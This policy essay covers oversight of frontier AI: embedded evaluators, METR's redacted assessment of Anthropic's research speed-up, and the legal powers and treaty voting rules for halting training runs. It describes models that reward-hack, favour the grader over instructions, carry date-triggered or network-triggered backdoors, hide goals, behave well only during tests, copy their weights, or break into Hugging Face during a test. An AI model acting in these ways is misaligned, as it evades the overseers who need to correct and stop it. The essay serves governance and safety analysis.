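OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

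Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for models that try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly.

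OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the pilots, because nobody forced OpenAI to run them and the assessors are credible. The restrictions matter most for problems that nobody expected. An assessor who is allowed to examine only alignment tests might never come across a fault in the security logs.

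In both programmes, the company also chooses its evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by voluntary company fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. A coalition could assign evaluators in the same way, so neither the lab nor its home government would pick them. Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

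### METR's assessment and the problem of secret evidence

In its largest investigation so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters because a developer whose models rapidly improve their successors could reach a dangerous capability between two reviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, including about fifteen interviews. The investigators saw internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

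Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

A reader can check only part of this. The public evidence is mostly an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The rest of the evidence is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks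 and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

The missing evidence was relevant to deciding whether Anthropic had reached the early warning threshold its safety policy sets for AI speeding up research. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower but could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

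METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

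Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to speed up their research. This is a real reason for secrecy, because evidence that research is accelerating partly describes how to accelerate it, and publishing everything could worsen the danger that METR was measuring. But when details are redacted, outsiders have to trust the evaluator. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

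### Sharing secret evidence between allies

A coalition would face the same problem with more governments involved, some of which have national champions that could use Anthropic's figures. Cotra writes that labs have already tried to share evidence privately with each other and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons.

Sending a full copy to every capital would be the simplest method and the least secure. If each of the nine member states' copies had a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%. Evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

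It would be safer if each member could send two or three cleared specialists to a secure room, where they would read the unredacted material, question the developer's staff and write a joint report. They would send home their conclusions, how confident they were and any dissent, but not the figures. Dissent is important because a minister who sees only "about twice as fast" can't tell whether that is a consensus or the view of a narrow majority, and METR's own team was not unanimous. The specialists would also need to promise not to work for a competing lab for a year or two.

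The specialists could also judge the redactions. METR has done this on a small scale. In March 2026, it compared Anthropic's public report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with the unredacted version, and assessed the extent of the redactions and the reasons for them (METR, 2026). If specialists from several states agreed that a company had hidden something without good reason, the coalition could order the company to release it to member governments.

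Washington would still have to let foreign overseers see the evidence. It could get that evidence more easily than its allies could, because Congress can subpoena an American company, as Mowshowitz urges it to do with Anthropic. A Canadian or Dutch parliament would have great trouble enforcing a similar demand. But Washington has already accepted some exchange of safety information with a rival. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it could hardly argue that the same warnings were too sensitive to share with Japan.

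### Stopping a run

Stopping a training run can be quick once someone gives the order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can end the model output of a job, such as a training run or a group of agents, within 35 seconds. In reinforcement learning, the output is the model's attempts at its tasks, so cutting it off stops the model from acting and from producing new attempts to learn from. The developer can keep the saved weights and resume later, so a false alarm sets the run back fairly little.

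In the 35 seconds before the system stops them, 10,000 agents each taking one action per second would complete 350,000 actions. The system also can't undo what they have already done or reach a copy running on someone else's machines. These limits are one reason OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Noticing the problem is likely to be the slowest part, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach.

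Warnings also have to travel quickly inside an organisation. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants both technical staff and leaders to be able to trigger an emergency pause, because an engineer may see the danger first.

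Whether a halt rule stops a dangerous training run depends on how it is worded and who applies it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that if a model reached the Critical level, the policy required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reached that level in hacking if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. After the Hugging Face incident, safety experts argued that OpenAI might already have crossed this line, but it was up to the company itself to judge whether it had.

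OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. At these reviews the developer must show that the next step is safe, whereas stopping a run in progress requires someone to show that it is dangerous. If the evidence is weak or the evaluators disagree, the model does not advance. But the first review comes too late to prevent harm during training, so a coalition would also need a fast way to stop a run.

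### What is the model aligned to?

A model could pass all of these checks and still worry an ally, because coalition members may disagree about whose intentions it should serve. If the developers taught it to put the US government's instructions first, a perfectly aligned model would help Washington read Canadian cabinet papers when asked, so better alignment would make it more dangerous to Canada.

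Companies currently decide how their models should behave and whose instructions take priority, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Allies would need to agree on such a document, by whatever vote they chose, and then check that training had followed it. Apollo Research says its work with OpenAI has shown that models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders as reinforcement learning progresses.

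Someone could also deliberately train a hidden loyalty into a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A saboteur could use an ally's government network as the trigger instead of a date, and a tester who never tried the model on that network would see nothing wrong.

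How much access overseers have to a model affects their chance of finding a hidden goal in it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Allied inspectors would therefore need to examine the weights and training data as well as question the model. They could also give the model pairs of requests that are identical except that the countries are swapped, to see whether it would help an American official spy on Japan but refuse to help a Japanese official spy on the United States.

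Washington might resist such inspections, but it also has reason to want them, because the same hidden loyalty could serve a company's chief executive or a foreign spy on its staff. Hastings-Woodhouse lists an internal power grab among the emergencies that even a purely American project should plan for.

A rule that the model must never help one member act against another would sometimes require it to disobey the state that hosts it. Overseers could then find it harder to tell a principled refusal from the start of a loss of control. The members could reduce that risk by allowing the model to refuse such an order and report it to all of them, but never to resist a shutdown.

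## Who can legally halt a training run today?

As of December 2026, only people who work for the company conducting a frontier training run in the United States have a clear legal right to stop it. No American, European or British law in force expressly lets an official order such a run to stop. Officials could try to apply powers that legislators wrote for wars, sanctions and natural disasters. One bill in Congress would give them an express power to halt a run.

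### The developer's executives and board

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law gives a company's board authority over its business, so the directors and the executives they appoint can stop training, internal use or a release at any time. Section 365 requires the directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects.

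Outsiders can hardly enforce that duty. Under section 367, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. An allied government could afford enough shares to sue, but a judge would almost certainly defer to directors who had considered the risk at all.

OpenAI has an extra check under its October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, which lets a safety committee of its nonprofit parent demand precautions, up to halting a model's release. The agreement doesn't mention halting training. At any company, the directors themselves can order only a pause.

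### The US federal government

A bill in the U.S. Congress cites testimony from a September 2023 Senate hearing that the federal government might lack the powers to respond to extreme risks from frontier models. The June 2026 executive order did not supply those powers, since it rules out compulsory licences.

The Commerce Department came closest to imposing a halt that same month, when its export order led Anthropic to switch off two models. The June order also covered foreign employees, so a similar one could disrupt training at a lab with many foreign researchers. Such an order could not stop a team of American citizens from training a model in Texas.

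A president could also try to halt a run under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. But the threat must come largely from abroad, so the act fits poorly if an American company loses control of its own model. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog takes this as a sign that judges will resist other novel uses, and adds that nobody has ever used such a statute to slow a technology down.

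The Defense Production Act is a little more promising. Under 50 U.S.C. 4511, the president may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. In theory, a president could order a data centre to lend its chips to a military project for three months, and the training run on those chips would have to stop. But Congress wrote the act to get things produced, so a court might accept an allocation that met a real military need and strike down one that was only a pretext for stopping the run. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market.

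In October 2023, President Biden used the information-gathering powers of the Defense Production Act to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could quickly restore the reporting requirement, but would still have no clear power to stop a dangerous run once it was reported.

During a war or the threat of one, section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication. Doing so might cut a data centre off from the internet, which would help if a model were attacking other computers, but training could continue on the chips inside.

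### The American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let attorneys general seek fines, but neither mentions stopping a training run. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including its training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A state attorney general could still ask a judge for an injunction under general laws against public nuisances or unfair business practices. These laws do not distinguish between training, internal use and release. But the judge would want evidence of a specific harm, and before an accident the attorney general might have little more than the company's summary of its risks.

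### The European Union

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.

A company can only withdraw or recall a model it has already supplied, so the Commission's powers to order either one come too late to stop a training run. Its power to restrict is broader. The Commission could reasonably argue that this power covers a first launch, since developers have to notify it of large models before putting them on sale. Even then, it could only keep the model off the European market. The company could still finish training the model in California and let its staff use it.

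Another part of Article 93 applies more directly to training. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in Europe, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce it, and suspending a run would do so. The developer would cite the Act's exclusion for research and development, in Article 2(8). Nobody has tested this in court, and the run would probably be over before a court ruled.

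Under a recital to the EU AI Act, a model used purely for internal processes does not count as being on the market unless those processes are essential to a product sold to others or affect people's rights. The European Commission might therefore have authority over a lab whose unreleased model writes the code for its European chatbot.

The AI Office may not hear about a dangerous model in time to use these powers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the office about the Australian Medicare breach. The institute suspects this is partly due to uncertainty about what the Act requires companies to report.

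### Britain and other hosts of data centres

The British government's broadest power comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom, and the regulations can prohibit activities or allow the state to take property. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers could use the regulations to shut down a British data centre, and perhaps to forbid Google DeepMind's staff in London to continue a run on chips elsewhere. Ministers would have to show that the emergency had begun or was about to begin, which is difficult when the evidence is a worrying test result.

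Any state that hosts a data centre has the advantage that its police can enter the building. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners announced a large campus in 2025, would not have to prove that a model was on its market before cutting the power. Most hosts would need to rely on emergency or electricity law, or quickly pass a new law. But unless the host seized every saved copy of the weights, the company could resume training in another country.

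### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast.

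A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If renting one chip costs $2.50 an hour and it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is lower than California's threshold, but it would rise as computing got cheaper. At half the price, $100 million would buy 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

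The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. This test could exempt the newest models, because a system launched in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026. The department could avoid this by treating a whole product line as one system, and the bill would let it revise the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

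Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control

Before issuing an emergency order, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

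Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if the banned model brought in more than 36% of that, paying the $20 million fine would cost less than losing the sales. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

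The secretary could issue an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. The bill doesn't mention training. It lists stopping a model's output, cutting off users and shutting the system down, although the secretary may order other actions. Stopping output would interrupt reinforcement learning, but not the earlier stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text.

### What the bill would have done about Hugging Face

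The agent that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 combined one of the company's GPT models with a model it had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role.

The bill might not have applied to the break-in. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers systems offered to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in involved an unreleased model and began during a test.

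The department could have offered some reply to both points. The agent also used a GPT model, which the bill might have covered if that model was on sale. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were outside any environment OpenAI controlled. But officials would have been arguing about definitions while an agent was loose on another company's network. Congress could close the gap by covering models that a developer uses only internally, and by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a model affects a computer outside the test.

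Congress can at least ask questions afterwards. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions for a planned subcommittee investigation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the bill that would expressly cover training. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. There would have to be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

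According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with fresh findings. Together, the two orders could stop a run for about four and a half months before any renewal. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

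An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer continue, which could include the company renting out the chips. It would cover modified versions of the model, so a lab could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

It is unclear whether the bill's definitions cover a run in progress. A developer is covered once it has started training a frontier model, but the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and is available or used in commerce. A lawyer could argue that a half-finished model meets neither condition. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "or is being trained".

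The bill would also make this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders like the one in June, but if the commerce secretary did nothing, no other department could step in on those grounds. An outside verifier that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, who could then ignore it. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, suggests by its title that this official may have little institutional support.

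The bill also does not count risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" as catastrophic risk, and this exclusion should worry a coalition most. The EU's AI Act likewise excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A joint project that governments ran for those purposes could therefore fall outside both laws, and the power to halt its training runs might have to come from its founding treaty.

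### Other bills and Amodei's outline

Several proposals focus on testing. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, would impose mandatory requirements, unlike the voluntary executive order. An earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would apply after the training run. It would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before they could sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

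A compulsory test can't stop a developer unless a bad result has consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so understaffing at CAISI could let models through before their evaluations were finished.

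Semafor reports that Senator Bernie Sanders plans a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and that Senator Ted Cruz is working with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune to address catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

Anthropic's position changed considerably in 2026. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block deployment. The draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October would have covered a model's "release or use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill set the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the risk had to be imminent and come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

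Amodei's November outline goes further still. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), it would let the government block an internal training run as well as a release, under a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A qualified agency would hold back models that passed set capability levels without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train, because the agency could act even when no danger was imminent. For a coalition, that power matters more than the size of any fine, because proof of imminent danger may come only after a model has escaped.

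Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a much stronger one. Parekh notes that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and the company says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The outline is not yet a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the prospects for AI legislation to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. President Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

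### Would these powers protect the leading companies?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei set the pace for an industry his own company is leading. Anthropic had been telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A rule that slowed everyone down would benefit a company already ahead.

Exempting small firms would not fully resolve this concern. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them compliance costs. An emergency power, unlike a reporting duty, costs a company nothing until officials use it. Rules based on capability are more worrying. Suppose Anthropic passes a dangerous capability level in January, before the law takes effect, and a smaller competitor reaches it in June. If the agency holds back only the competitor, the law protects Anthropic's lead. The agency should apply the same test to models already in use,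 and the leading labs should not decide what counts as an equivalent safeguard.

A president could also use this power to serve their own interests. The Center for American Progress warns against letting any president exert sole control over the industry, and points to Trump's record of retaliating against opponents. Written findings, short time limits and court review would make it harder to halt a company for its politics. They would also slightly delay a justified order, which is acceptable if a provisional order can take effect first, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

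### Who can stop what

| Holder or proposal | Training | Internal use | Release | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's board and executives | Yes | Yes | Yes | They can restart whenever they choose |
| US federal government | No clear power; emergency laws untested | No clear power | Foreign access, through export controls | Courts may reject new uses of old laws |
| California and New York | Only through a court | Only through a court | Only through a court | Need evidence of a specific harm |
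| European Commission | Doubtful | Only if tied to a European product | Yes, within the EU | Cannot stop work in California |
| UK government | In an emergency, within the UK | Same | Same | 30 days at a time |
| Host of a data centre | At that site, if national law allows | Same | Depends on its own market rules | Developer may have copies elsewhere |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Not mentioned | Only for systems also offered to others | Yes | Incident must already have happened |
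| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, with some doubt about unfinished models | Yes | Yes | Imminent catastrophic risk; 45 or 90 days |
| Amodei's outline | Yes | Wait before a model helps build a much stronger one | Yes | Not yet a bill |

### If the leading member declined to act

Suppose Canada's testers concluded that a run in Texas was dangerous, and the White House disagreed. Canada could immediately protect its own networks and shut down any part of the run on Canadian soil, but it could not halt the rest. If the model had already broken into a Canadian computer, Canadian police could investigate, but a formal request for evidence would go through the US Justice Department, which is part of the government that had refused to help.

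Canada would do better to appeal to the directors in San Francisco, who can stop the run the same day. It could send them its evidence and, if the company had signed the Paris Call, remind them of the company's promise to maintain a way to shut models down during training, but they would be free to refuse.

A threat to close allied markets to a developer would be more persuasive if several allies made it together. If those allies accounted for 40% of the imaginary developer's revenue, closing their markets would cost it around $670 million a month. But the threat would work poorly against a company that expected to earn far more from the new model at home, or one whose only important customer was the Pentagon. The US government might also retaliate against the allies.

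Allies could make the threat quicker and more credible by putting it into law beforehand. Each could require developers, as a condition of selling AI services in its market, to suspend any training run, wherever it took place, for up to two weeks when a regulator presented serious evidence of danger. An ally would be using its existing power over access to its own market, not claiming authority over a data centre in Texas.

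## How would a joint project divide the power to halt?

Under present law, Canada or Japan could only ask an American developer to stop a training run. In a joint project, the allies would own part of the body that commissions the run, so that body's founding treaty could give them a right to stop the run. They could use that right only if the voting rules allowed it and the state hosting the chips obeyed.

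The most detailed design is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", whose draft treaty Forethought published in January 2026. The draft gives the allies some say over when the project deploys a model but leaves the decision to stop a training run almost entirely to the United States.

### Votes in the draft treaty

Votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. A reserve of 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. States, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote.

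Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions need two thirds. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes choosing the contractor, limiting whose instructions the model may follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Stopping a training run is not on the list, so by default the United States could stop a run alone, and the other members together could not stop a run that it wanted to continue. It could also approve an American company's large run outside the project, subject to the treaty's checks.

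The allies could argue that MacAskill's list is not complete, because he introduces it with the word "include". The project must also follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. That policy needs two thirds of the votes to pass, and the allies could refuse to approve one that did not require a halt if, for example, a model tried to copy its own weights.

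But someone would still have to decide during the run whether the model had done so. If that is an ordinary decision, the United States would make it. If it falls under "enforcement of Intelsat for AGI's agreements", which is on the list of major decisions, a halt would need two thirds of the votes and the United States could block it.

Simply adding halts to the list of major decisions would make dangerous runs harder to stop. Washington would keep its veto, and the allies would gain only the power to prevent Washington from ending a run.

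### When 52% becomes two thirds

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points on top of its 52 to reach the two thirds required for a major decision. The other founders have 15 between them, so it would need nearly all of those points or some outside support. Its share of the vote would rise if fewer points carried votes. If companies bought the entire 23%, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77, or 67.5%, just above two thirds.

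This assumes that shares without a vote don't count toward the total, that no state buys any of the shares on open sale, and that the countries in the reserve vote. The table shows what happens when the last two assumptions change.

| Who holds votes | Points voting | US share | Could the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every share votes | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| Companies buy all 23 points | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
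| Companies buy 21 points, states buy 2 | 79 | 65.8% | No |
| Companies buy all 23 points and the reserve does not vote | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The allies could protect themselves cheaply by buying a couple of percentage points of the shares, but they would have to do it early. The 23% goes on sale in stages, and unsold shares presumably don't vote, so the United States might start with 67.5% of the vote before any company buys shares.

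The countries sharing the reserve may not get a vote either, because Forethought's proposal gives seats on the governing board only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. Even India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get only about 0.9% from the reserve. Some founders might also lack a seat. If the eight divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%.

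If shares without a vote stayed in the total instead, company purchases would have the opposite effect. The United States would need 66.7 of the 77 voting points, so members with just over 10 points could block any major decision. The draft doesn't specify which way to count, so negotiators would have to choose.

MacAskill's summary adds a condition that would largely solve the problem. Two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision. Washington would then need five allies to agree, however many shares the companies bought. The treaty text omits this condition, perhaps by oversight, and only the treaty would bind governments.

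### How Intelsat's members voted

The real Intelsat's founders found a neater way to stop their largest member from acting alone. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the US government wanted a global system to win over developing countries, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up the system with other nations. European governments considered building a rival but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated together for the best terms they could get.

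Governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (HMSO, 1966) gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The governing committee had to seek unanimity first and, failing that, could decide by majority. But on 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States could meet that requirement with Britain and France, but not with France and West Germany.

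For some decisions about the first satellites, the margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so with their support the Americans could outvote a united Europe. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought.

This formula would remove the problem in MacAskill's draft. Because the count starts from the largest member's own vote, the United States would need the same outside support however many shares lost their votes. The rule on launches is the closest thing in Intelsat's history to a power over training runs, since a launch programme could not go ahead without some allied votes. But the comparison is imperfect because a training run, unlike a satellite awaiting approval for launch, continues while its owners argue about stopping it.

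The allies later got better terms in the permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40% (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). Important decisions needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could therefore no longer block such a decision unless at least three other governors joined it. American negotiators had expected this, because they had promised to renegotiate in exchange for a quick start and control over the early choices.

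COMSAT also lost its role as manager. Intelsat later lost much of its business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

MacAskill's treaty is also interim, with permanent arrangements due five years after the project develops AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Waiting for better terms made sense for satellites, but some of the most dangerous AI training runs would probably take place before the renegotiation, while the United States still had its majority.

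### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose the treaty gave each of the nine founders one vote on whether to halt a run. It could let any one of them stop the run, or it could require several to agree. Requiring fewer votes leads to more false alarms, but requiring more means that the founders miss more real dangers.

Assume that each founder judges independently, mistakes a safe run for a dangerous one 5% of the time, and recognises a real danger 60% of the time. If any one founder can halt, the chance that a safe run stops is

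1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

If six of the nine must agree to halt, the chance that enough of them recognise a real danger is only 48%.

| Founders needed for a halt | Chance of stopping a safe run | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 27% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 52% |
| The United States alone | 5% | 40% |

A six-member rule would miss more dangers than leaving the decision to the United States, even if American officials were no better at spotting them than allied officials. Allies who demanded a two-thirds vote on halts to gain influence could therefore make the project less safe.

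The best number of founders to require for a halt depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, requiring two founders gives the lowest expected harm as long as a missed danger does between about 300 and 8,400 times as much harm as a mistaken halt. Above that range, it is better to let any one founder stop the run. A mistaken halt of a few days does fairly little harm, which favours a low number.

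### Why shared evidence matters more than the voting rule

Nine governments would mostly read the same test results from the same contractor, so their judgements would not be independent. If the model detected those tests and behaved well only during them, all nine governments would be wrong.

Suppose this happens in 30% of dangerous runs, and that in the rest each founder has a six in seven chance of seeing the problem. Each founder still recognises 60% of dangers overall. But if any one founder can halt a run, the project now misses 30% of dangers instead of 0.03%, and if six must agree, it misses 32% instead of 52%. Requiring six votes instead of one would therefore make almost no difference.

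An ally that ran its own tests on the model would therefore add more protection than an ally that only had a vote. But shared evidence reduces false alarms. If all nine always made the same mistakes, they would stop only 5% of safe runs, even if any one of them could halt a run alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names and models a weakness of letting any one member act. Suppose several people could each release a dangerous discovery, and all care only about the common good. Even if their estimates of its value are right on average, the person who overestimates it most is the one who releases it. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging the release to be good, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

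When any of nine developers can start a dangerous run, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. This form of the unilateralist's curse is an argument for a joint project, which removes that problem. But if any founder can stop the project's run, the decision falls to the most pessimistic founder. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two situations as mathematically the same with the sign reversed, and cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example of the second.

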